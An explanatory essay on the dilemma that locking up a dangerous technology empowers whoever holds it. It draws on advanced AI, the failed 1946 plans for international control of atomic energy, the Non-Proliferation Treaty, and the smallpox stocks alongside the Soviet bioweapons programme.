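# Whether the security of powerful technologies can be governed when their power goes to whoever controls them

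## Why protecting a powerful technology also empowers its holder

Some technologies can do so much damage that people propose locking them up, licensing them, or having a trusted party build them first. Governments have locked up nuclear weapons and stocks of the smallpox virus, and people now make similar proposals for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each of these measures leaves someone in possession of the technology. If one country holds the only stock of a weapon, it no longer has to fear an attack with that weapon, but every other country still does.

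If a dangerous capability spreads, any party that has it may misuse it, out of malice or by accident. If only a few parties keep it, they gain power over everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end civilization, concludes, "Neither pattern is automatically safe." It also argues, fairly, that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated control has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the usual means of correction fail.

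Political scientists call an older form of this problem the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a formal model of it and found the danger smaller than the standard account implies. Generals who overthrow the government must then face the foreign enemy themselves, so a strong enemy tends to keep them loyal. Because that loyalty depends on an outside threat, the finding is much less reassuring for a technology that leaves its holder without any serious rival. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds that soldiers can also betray the government by standing aside and letting a rebellion win. The holder of a protective technology can likewise decline to use it to protect others.

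### The terms

A holder is the person, company, state or other body that can decide how to use a technology. The word carries no legal meaning here, so a thief who copies the plans becomes a holder.

A dual-use technology's protective or peaceful uses depend on the same capability as its harmful ones, so nobody can remove the harmful uses without affecting the others. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the example of an AI model that helps design drugs and may also help someone make a new pathogen.

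Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, and it happens much more easily with some technologies than others. As *Three Lenses* notes, a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads easily once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the spread of a system can do harm even if the system is useless as a weapon, because it can still help its holders build better AI, and a pause gets harder to agree on as more parties become able to do that.

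Power is concentrated when a few people can impose their will and others can no longer check or remove them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for the extreme case in AI. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company might acquire power through AI without ever meeting the other two conditions.

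Some philosophers would say that a company controlling a powerful technology is not harmless even if it never misuses it, because they count people as free only if nobody is in a position to exercise arbitrary power over them. On this view, a slave with a permissive master is still a slave. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) applies this view to technology and distinguishes three protections against a powerful actor: the power does not exist, other institutions restrain the actor, or the actor chooses not to use the power. The last is the weakest. Iran's government spent some 15 years building a system of digital censorship and surveillance, with support from Chinese companies, and then used it to crush protests in which at least 7,000 people died. Locking up a technology gives people the first protection against everyone except its holder, but they must rely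 on the holder's self-restraint unless somebody also builds institutions to restrain the holder.

### Why "friendly" is not a fixed property

The usual reply is that the right people should hold the technology. People who say this divide actors into friendly and unfriendly according to whom they trust with it. That judgement can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

The government that controls a powerful technology can change. The Nazi party, for example, took over a country that was already a great power. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites the research institute V-Dem, which classes about half of the world's countries as autocratic. The article adds that the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago. An international body could also be captured. If it governed the whole world, it might be worse than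 a captured state, because there would be no foreign army to defeat it, and foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes.

A holder whose intentions stay good can also lose the technology when insiders defect or spies steal it. Stead and Hobbs note that control of AI systems can pass almost instantly when an outsider hacks them, when someone gives them a hidden loyalty, or when a government takes them by policy or force.

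A holder's interests also shift, partly because of the power itself. *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, makes this argument about rulers with advanced AI. People who start out well-meaning still have to care about others as long as they need them. Large projects have always needed many willing workers (the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak), but a holder with an AI workforce could do without most of them. Once secure, that holder can easily disregard other people's interests when they become inconvenient. This is why people worry about AI-enabled coups, in which the threat comes from the technology's lawful holder.

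Officials in Washington and Beijing would write very different lists of trustworthy actors, each with their own country at the top. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) challenges Americans who want to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that even after an American victory, liberal democracy would depend on the "goodwill and competence" of the few people in control of the system.

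Some people who control powerful technologies concede that their own power is a concern. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed authoritarian governments as a danger and then named AI companies as "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) reported his discomfort with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". These statements don't commit him to anything, but they make the concern harder to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice.

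### A worked example

A small calculation makes the trade-off clearer. All of its starting numbers are invented.

Suppose 20 holders have a technology that can cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing one by misusing it. Over 50 years, that makes 1,000 holder-years, so the chance of at least one such misuse is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a single holder, there are only 50 holder-years, and the chance is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

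*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to the survival of whole civilizations. With E holders and a yearly misuse chance of P for each, the probability of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. That is 35 years for the 20 holders above and 700 years for one. To estimate how large E could become in biology, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were more than 1.5 million, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. Few of these people could build a weapon today. But if a new technique let 10,000 of them build one, and each had a yearly misuse chance of only one in ten million, the risk of catastrophe would reach 1% in about ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry, arguing hypothetically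 that if any new technology had some chance of destroying the world, humanity might need preventive policing and global governance to avoid catastrophe.

Counting misuse alone, restricting the technology to one holder is much safer. But if that holder also has a 1% chance per year of seizing lasting control over everyone else, the risk of seizure over 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The chance of misuse, seizure or both is then about 42%. One holder still looks safer than 20, but a very small change in the assumptions would reverse the order.

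| Yearly chance of misuse, per holder | Yearly chance that a sole holder seizes control | Disaster within 50 years, 20 holders | Disaster within 50 years, one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% | 65% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 39% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 63% | 6% |

Either doubling the chance of seizure or halving the chance of misuse is enough to make the 20 holders the better choice. The table also treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe should prefer the 20 holders even with the first row's numbers.

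The 0.03% in the last row comes from a published guess by the economist Bryan Caplan. Writing on Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last a thousand or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes his estimates of 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. Spread evenly over the thousand years, 25% is about 0.03% a year, which makes a sole holder look very safe. But Caplan warned those who want to unite the world against catastrophe that "unification itself is the greater threat". The two positions are compatible because he would reject the misuse figure. Nuclear war aside, he doubted that any of the catastrophes under discussion threatened a person's life more than air travel does.

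Other estimates are no firmer. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about stable totalitarianism (25% that technology makes it possible, 25% that someone tries, 5% that the attempt succeeds) and gets about 0.3% over roughly the next century. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts. Under business as usual, the panel gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophe within five years from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) and 18.0% from power centralization (12.1 to 24.8). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that the panel ranked one danger above the other.

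It would be a mistake to use the 18% figure in the example, because the survey's category is much broader than permanent rule by one group. It includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Nobody can measure how often sole holders of such technologies seize control, because there is no record of such holders to draw on, and the misuse rate is hardly better known.

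### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats the 20 holders' failures as independent, but real holders may run the same faulty software or panic in the same crisis. If all 20 always failed together, the chance of a misuse within 50 years would drop from 63% to 5%, but any year with a misuse would have 20 of them. Holders also react to each other. Fear of a rival can make an attack less likely, because the rival would hit back, or more likely, because striking first seems safer.

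Averages also mislead. Sotos points out that a single holder who acquires the technology in order to use it has a P of 1, and the good behaviour of all the others then makes no difference. In the sole-holder case, a ruler who would seize lasting control is probably more likely to misuse the weapon too. The example also assumes that the 20 holders have no chance of seizing control, which understates the risk they pose.

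The biggest simplification may be the assumption that somebody can control how many holders there are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks how long each group needs to find an adequate substitute when a powerful AI model is kept from the public. Sophisticated attackers may find one sooner than scattered defenders, such as those who protect ordinary computer networks, in which case the restriction mainly delays the defenders. It can still be the better policy because it also stops some attackers, so its effects have to be compared for each group. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more sceptical about restricting models whose weights anyone can download. It argues that under present conditions such rules may reduce what governments can see without a proportionate reduction in risk.

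The number of holders might also grow regardless of what anyone decides. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compared a developer whose spending on computing power grows about 3.6-fold each year with one limited to $1,000 per training run. In their model, the leader's advantage first widens and then shrinks, because extra computing power yields smaller and smaller improvements. Their data on the cost of running models fit this pattern, but their data on training were inconclusive. They were also unsure whether the result holds for newer methods, in which a model learns from more than human text, so the result is weak evidence that a leader's advantage will fade on its own.

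### The options

80,000 Hours argues that regulation, international coordination and better technical safeguards could together manage the risk of misuse without a benevolent dictator. It also warns that a check on one holder can strengthen another, as when government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

Timing limits the choice. In AI, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments could lose the ability to hold development back. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards, when the restrictions would have to cover all the hardware that could run it. Real proposals also combine approaches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, expects a standoff between rival states and wants those states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists at the same time. The main options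 are these:

- Abstain or delay: nobody builds or keeps the technology, at least for now.
- Restrict it to trusted holders, through secrecy, licences or export controls.
- Own it jointly, under international control, meaning ownership or management by a body that answers to many states.
- Let a friendly actor lead, so that it is ahead when unfriendly ones catch up.
- Let rivals deter each other, through the threat of retaliation or sabotage.
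- Spread the means of defence, so that misuse does less harm.
- Bind the holder by rules and checks, with verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

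## Atomic energy and the failed plan for international ownership

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During that time it offered, with conditions, to hand the technology over to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

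The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada backed the idea. On 15 November 1945 they declared that atomic weapons were a previously unknown means of destruction, that there was no adequate defence against them and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 and asked it for a plan.

In Washington, five consultants spent about seven weeks working out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, appeared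 in March 1946. People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report because the group reported to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Most people who thought about the problem in 1945 started with the idea of a treaty in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants also started with this idea but unanimously abandoned it.

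The main reason for proposing international ownership was that a civilian programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. A reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium. An inspector at a legal plant can measure what goes in and out, but the danger depends on what the owner means to do with the material later, and other countries would have only the owner's word for that.

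The practical difficulties of inspection were serious on their own. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Good engineers wouldn't want a job looking for bad faith. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, so its inspectors wouldn't know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Worst of all, any country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

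The consultants didn't want to abolish inspection. They wanted to give the inspectors an easier question to answer.

### What the international authority would own

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan for international ownership depended on uranium. As far as anyone knew, no chain reaction was possible without it, and rich deposits occurred in relatively few places. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the report said, protection would be vastly more difficult. Bostrom later built a thought experiment on that possibility.

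The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three big problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. All other activities could stay in national or private hands, with licences where needed.

| Only the international authority may do it | Nations and companies may do it |
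|---|---|
| Prospect for, mine and refine uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium) | Use radioactive tracers in science and medicine |
| Enrich uranium-235 | Run small research reactors |
| Run reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Run power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research atomic explosives | Do other atomic research |

The weak entry in this table is denatured fuel, which was mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could undo the mixing with a large effort. Other scientists soon objected that the idea was impractical, and within weeks the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that Manhattan Project scientists had met to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that history has not supported the idea. Without denaturing,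 the power reactors belong in the left-hand column, and the authority would have had to own far more of the industry than the consultants intended. Even on the consultants' own assumptions, the authority would have generated about half of all atomic power.

The plan called for a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own or lease the world's uranium, run the mines and dangerous plants, and lease safer fuel to nations. The Authority would also do research on bombs, because otherwise it might not recognise a new way of making one.

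International ownership would have made violations easier to prove. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to establish what the uranium was for. Under the plan only the Authority could mine it, so any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". A government that wanted a bomb would have to hide every step from the mine onwards or openly seize one of the Authority's plants, and a seizure would give other countries time to respond.

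The consultants admitted that nobody would stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory. A UN guard at a plant would be little more than a token against that country's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. The Authority would be the only legal holder of the plants and stockpiles, but in a crisis several states could take control of them at short notice, and each would know that the others could do so.

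Barnard and colleagues were vaguer about who would govern the Authority. Some UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, and the International Court might decide whether its staff could enter a suspected site. They left the rest to negotiation. But they said plainly that as long as every plant stood in the United States, other countries had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret bomb programmes of their own.

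### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their work. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech to the UN commission on 14 June.

Baruch kept the Authority but put punishment at the centre of the plan. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for possessing a bomb illegally, separating bomb material, seizing a plant, obstructing the Authority or running a dangerous project without its licence. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. His reason was that a country that seized a plant might, by his estimate, have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

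Baruch also settled when the United States would stop making bombs, which Acheson's committee had deliberately left open. The country would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the order. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would outlaw atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one for exchanging information and one for compliance, and the veto would stay. At the end of July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting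 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. Under his plan, however, any of the five powers could veto sanctions against itself.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported the vote for the New York Herald Tribune, and a cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) gives the same figures. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council. Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left, since Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority. The Australians also noted Gromyko's demand that a decision on banning the weapons come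 first.

The vote did not put any plan into effect. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and any plan would still have needed a treaty. The United States eventually proposed suspending the commission's work. The Ukrainian Soviet delegate told the Council that this would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national armaments. The commission ended in 1952.

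### Who has to disarm first

The two plans had the same stated goal, a world in which no country owned atomic bombs, but they differed in who took the risk during the transition.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A worldwide survey of uranium, then control of mines | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Later steps | The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Committees exchange information and check compliance |
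| American bombs go | At the end | At the start |
| Who must trust first | The Soviet Union, that America will disarm after learning its secrets | The United States, that the Soviet Union is not building a bomb in secret |

It is hard to persuade a country to move first in a deal when the other side might cheat. Suppose a country gains G if both sides carry out the deal, and loses L if it moves first and the other side cheats. If p is the chance that the other side keeps its word, moving first is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently, if p is greater than L / (G + L). If the loss from being cheated is three times the gain from the deal, the country needs to be more than 75% sure of its rival. Few people in Washington or Moscow were that sure of each other in 1946.

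Dividing the deal into stages helps because a betrayal then affects only one stage, and each kept promise builds some confidence in the next. The UN commission's mandate called for stages for this reason. But some steps are irreversible, such as revealing where a country's uranium is.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, criticized the Baruch Plan by arguing that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards, America's ignorance of its atomic research and America's ignorance of its uranium. The United States had bombs, factories, bombers and bases, and was asking to see both Soviet cards before it decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the early stages having given up very little. The consultants had used the same feature to reassure American readers, pointing out that the plants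 would still be in the United States if the plan collapsed during the transition.

Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that no secret programme existed would also have given them a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied one side without the other seeing it as a threat to its existence.

The veto looks like a distraction compared with this. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both argued at the time that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could still go to war whatever the Security Council did. But the Soviet fear of being outvoted was real. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American", and a ten-to-nothing vote is unlikely to have changed his mind.

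A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet papers collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials regarded the bomb as the "winning weapon" and expected to stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, though they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

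### The case for using the monopoly

Some people wanted the United States to impose a settlement while it still could. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan, and bombing Soviet atomic facilities if it refused. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, also favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

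Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One audience member remembered him going further and arguing that America could prevent a war far worse than either world war only by attacking first, because the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and the two powers would then fight sooner or later. Scholars have debated whether Russell ever advocated an attack rather than just a threat.

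The conclusion is hard to escape if a much worse war is certain, but that certainty came from a reading of history, and the two powers never fought that war. They may have been lucky, so the outcome doesn't prove that the danger was small. The case still shows how a confident forecast can lead a humane person to recommend killing millions of people.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no American government followed the advice:

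- The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with problems in assembling and delivering them.
- American planners didn't know where many of the targets were, and Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered.
- The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. By Zaidi and Dafoe's crude estimate, millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more people in allied countries would have died.
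- The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought a surprise attack was against American principles.
- Officials were overconfident. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, so there seemed to be no hurry.

Quieter pressure didn't work either. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped the bomb would give him more leverage with the Soviets, but he turned to cooperation late in 1945 after finding that it didn't.

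The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and didn't use it to rule the world, but this is weak evidence that a friendly sole holder can be trusted. Only one of the five reasons for its restraint has much to do with conscience. The others concern weak means, high costs and bad information, and fewer of them would have applied to a holder with thousands of bombs and good maps.

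### The bargain that came later

What the world got in the end was much closer to the scheme that the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects facilities that belong to states. It does not own the world's mines or reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and gave most countries a duty to accept the agency's inspections. Its main terms are these:

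- The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not give the weapons to anyone or help others to make them.
- All other members promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.
- Every member may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology should share it.
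- Every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the dispute over the order of disarmament without resolving it. Like the Baruch Plan, it put controls before disarmament. States without the bomb accepted an immediate duty not to acquire it, which inspectors could check, while states that had the bomb agreed to negotiate disarmament with no deadline.

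Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the original five, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The consultants had worried about this kind of diversion.

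Still, only nine countries have the bomb, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it during the 1970s. South Africa built a handful of weapons but dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The NPT is only part of the reason the number is so small, because American alliances also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. The consultants saw "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection, which was too pessimistic if security means that few countries have the bomb, but right if it means that none do. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and the NPT did not get rid of them.

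Critics of the treaty have long complained that it makes a temporary lead permanent, because a country's rights depend on whether it tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid", and the historian Shane Maddock used the same phrase as the title of a book on American atomic policy. The five recognised nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, to which the IAEA reports violations, so each can veto action against itself or an ally. Baruch had wanted to abolish that veto. Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours don't have it, and in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many of them have since lost patience, and 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

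In 2026 the NPT was still in force, but its members could agree on little. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May in deadlock over Iran, after regional disputes had also caused the conferences of 2015 and 2022 to fail. In a newspaper interview, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (Chernenko, 2026), Russia's chief delegate blamed Israeli and American actions, among other causes. Half a year later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) described the members as still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain. Members' obligations still apply after a failed conference, but the failure gives countries without the bomb another reason to doubt that the nuclear powers will ever keep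 their side.

### What AI writers take from the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history for people who think about governing AI. Their most hopeful finding is that a proposal which would normally sound naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has just failed badly. They also found, less hopefully, that support for international control was often shallow or cynical, that secrecy hindered the effort, and that better-organised policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

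Others draw more practical conclusions. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-limits campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be good for humanity, so an agreement should make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history of the NPT supports that view, although the partial measures applied mostly to countries that didn't have the weapon.

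All of this rests on one case, and AI differs from atomic energy in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies lead its development, and it is already worth a great deal of money, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in 1946. Delegates to the UN commission had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but governments may have to act on AI before a comparable disaster shows them the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a country can retaliate after any attack, while nobody has identified a similar point for AI. Without one, it is hard to say what a stable balance between rivals would look like.

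They also thought that nuclear activity was easier to verify. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) gives some grounds for disagreeing, at least about training the largest models. This training needs huge, visible data centres full of advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes an AI agency and a chip treaty modelled on the nuclear ones, but says the case for them would weaken if AI progress came to depend less on computing power.

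Controlling chips might work as controlling uranium was meant to in 1946, but only until someone has trained the model. The consultants' plan relied on a delay, which Baruch put at about 12 months, between a seizure and its consequences. A thief who copies a model's weights can run them as soon as suitable hardware is available, and there may be no visible sign of the theft because the owner still has the original.

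## Smallpox stocks and the trusted holder that made weapons

Governments never agreed to own atomic energy jointly, but they did agree to leave the smallpox virus with two trusted holders. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967, and the last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The disease was officially declared eradicated in 1980 (WHO, *Smallpox*). By then, as far as anyone knew, the virus survived only in laboratories.

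### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

Keeping smallpox in laboratories was not safe. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught the disease and died. Nobody has established exactly how she became infected, though Indiana University Libraries' *Russia and the United States* names a research laboratory at the school as the likely source.

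Other laboratories were already giving up their stocks, and the death in Birmingham gave them another reason. Third World Network, an advocacy group, counts 65 that had destroyed or transferred their virus by November 1978, leaving eleven that still held it. By the end of 1983 the only known stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow.

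The Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* reports that the two sites were chosen because they had been WHO's reference laboratories during the campaign and had the largest collections. Third World Network notes that observers often suspect Cold War politics was the reason. Both explanations may be right, since giving each superpower a site also meant that neither had to trust the other with the only stock.

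WHO supervises the two repositories but does not run them. Its staff inspect them every two years and process other scientists' requests for the virus's DNA, and a WHO committee has overseen all research on the live virus since 1999 (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). But the laboratories belong to the two governments, and WHO has no means of taking the virus away from them. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in the Siberian town of Koltsovo, without WHO's prior approval. Russia had a respectable reason, because the Moscow institute had poor security and the country was in turmoil, but Vector had been part of a secret weapons programme.

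### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union had seemed a natural choice to hold smallpox stocks because it had proposed eradicating the disease. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* credits the Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov with spearheading the effort. Zhdanov later chaired a secret council that guided the science behind Soviet biological weapons, according to the memoirs of Igor Domaradskij, his deputy there. It would have been hard to classify Zhdanov as either a friendly or an unfriendly actor.

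Much of the weapons work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation the government set up in the 1970s and passed off as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999.

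Alibek wrote that Soviet planners saw the eradication of smallpox as an opportunity, because countries would stop vaccinating and each year more people would have no immunity. Other schemes for restricting a dangerous technology can create the same incentive, because a cheat gains more the more completely everyone else gives up the technology and the defences against it.

Alibek later worked in the American biodefence industry, so he had a financial interest in people taking the threat seriously. But other evidence supports the outline of his story. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The journalist David Hoffman used the papers of a Communist Party official in *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former participants for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history so far.

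An accident at a Soviet military laboratory provides further evidence. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Some claims about the programme are much firmer than others:

| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
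|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned one | Several participants, Party papers, Yeltsin's admission | Established, though Russian officials later went back to denying it |
| The Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a military laboratory | Meselson and colleagues' map of the victims, Yeltsin's admission | Established |
| The programme developed smallpox as a weapon | Alibek and other former staff | Well supported |
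| The military kept about 20 tons of smallpox ready | Mainly Alibek | Uncertain, as foreign inspectors have never seen the military site |
| A smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, in 1971 followed a weapons test | A former Soviet health official's statement, decades later | Plausible but disputed |
| Other countries obtained Soviet smallpox | Intelligence reports, speculation | Weak |

### Why the treaty did not catch it

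The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. Members may not make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording keeps vaccine research legal, but it makes a violation depend on what the owner intends, and a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike from outside and, to some extent, from inside. Acheson's consultants had seen the same difficulty with reactors.

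The convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the Nixon administration, which had just closed the American programme, thought biological weapons had so little military value that inspections weren't essential. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When American officials asked about Sverdlovsk in 1980, they were told that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and they had no right to send inspectors to check.

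Former Soviet participants have said that many of them assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of American laboratories might have weakened that belief, so the lack of verification probably did harm in both directions.

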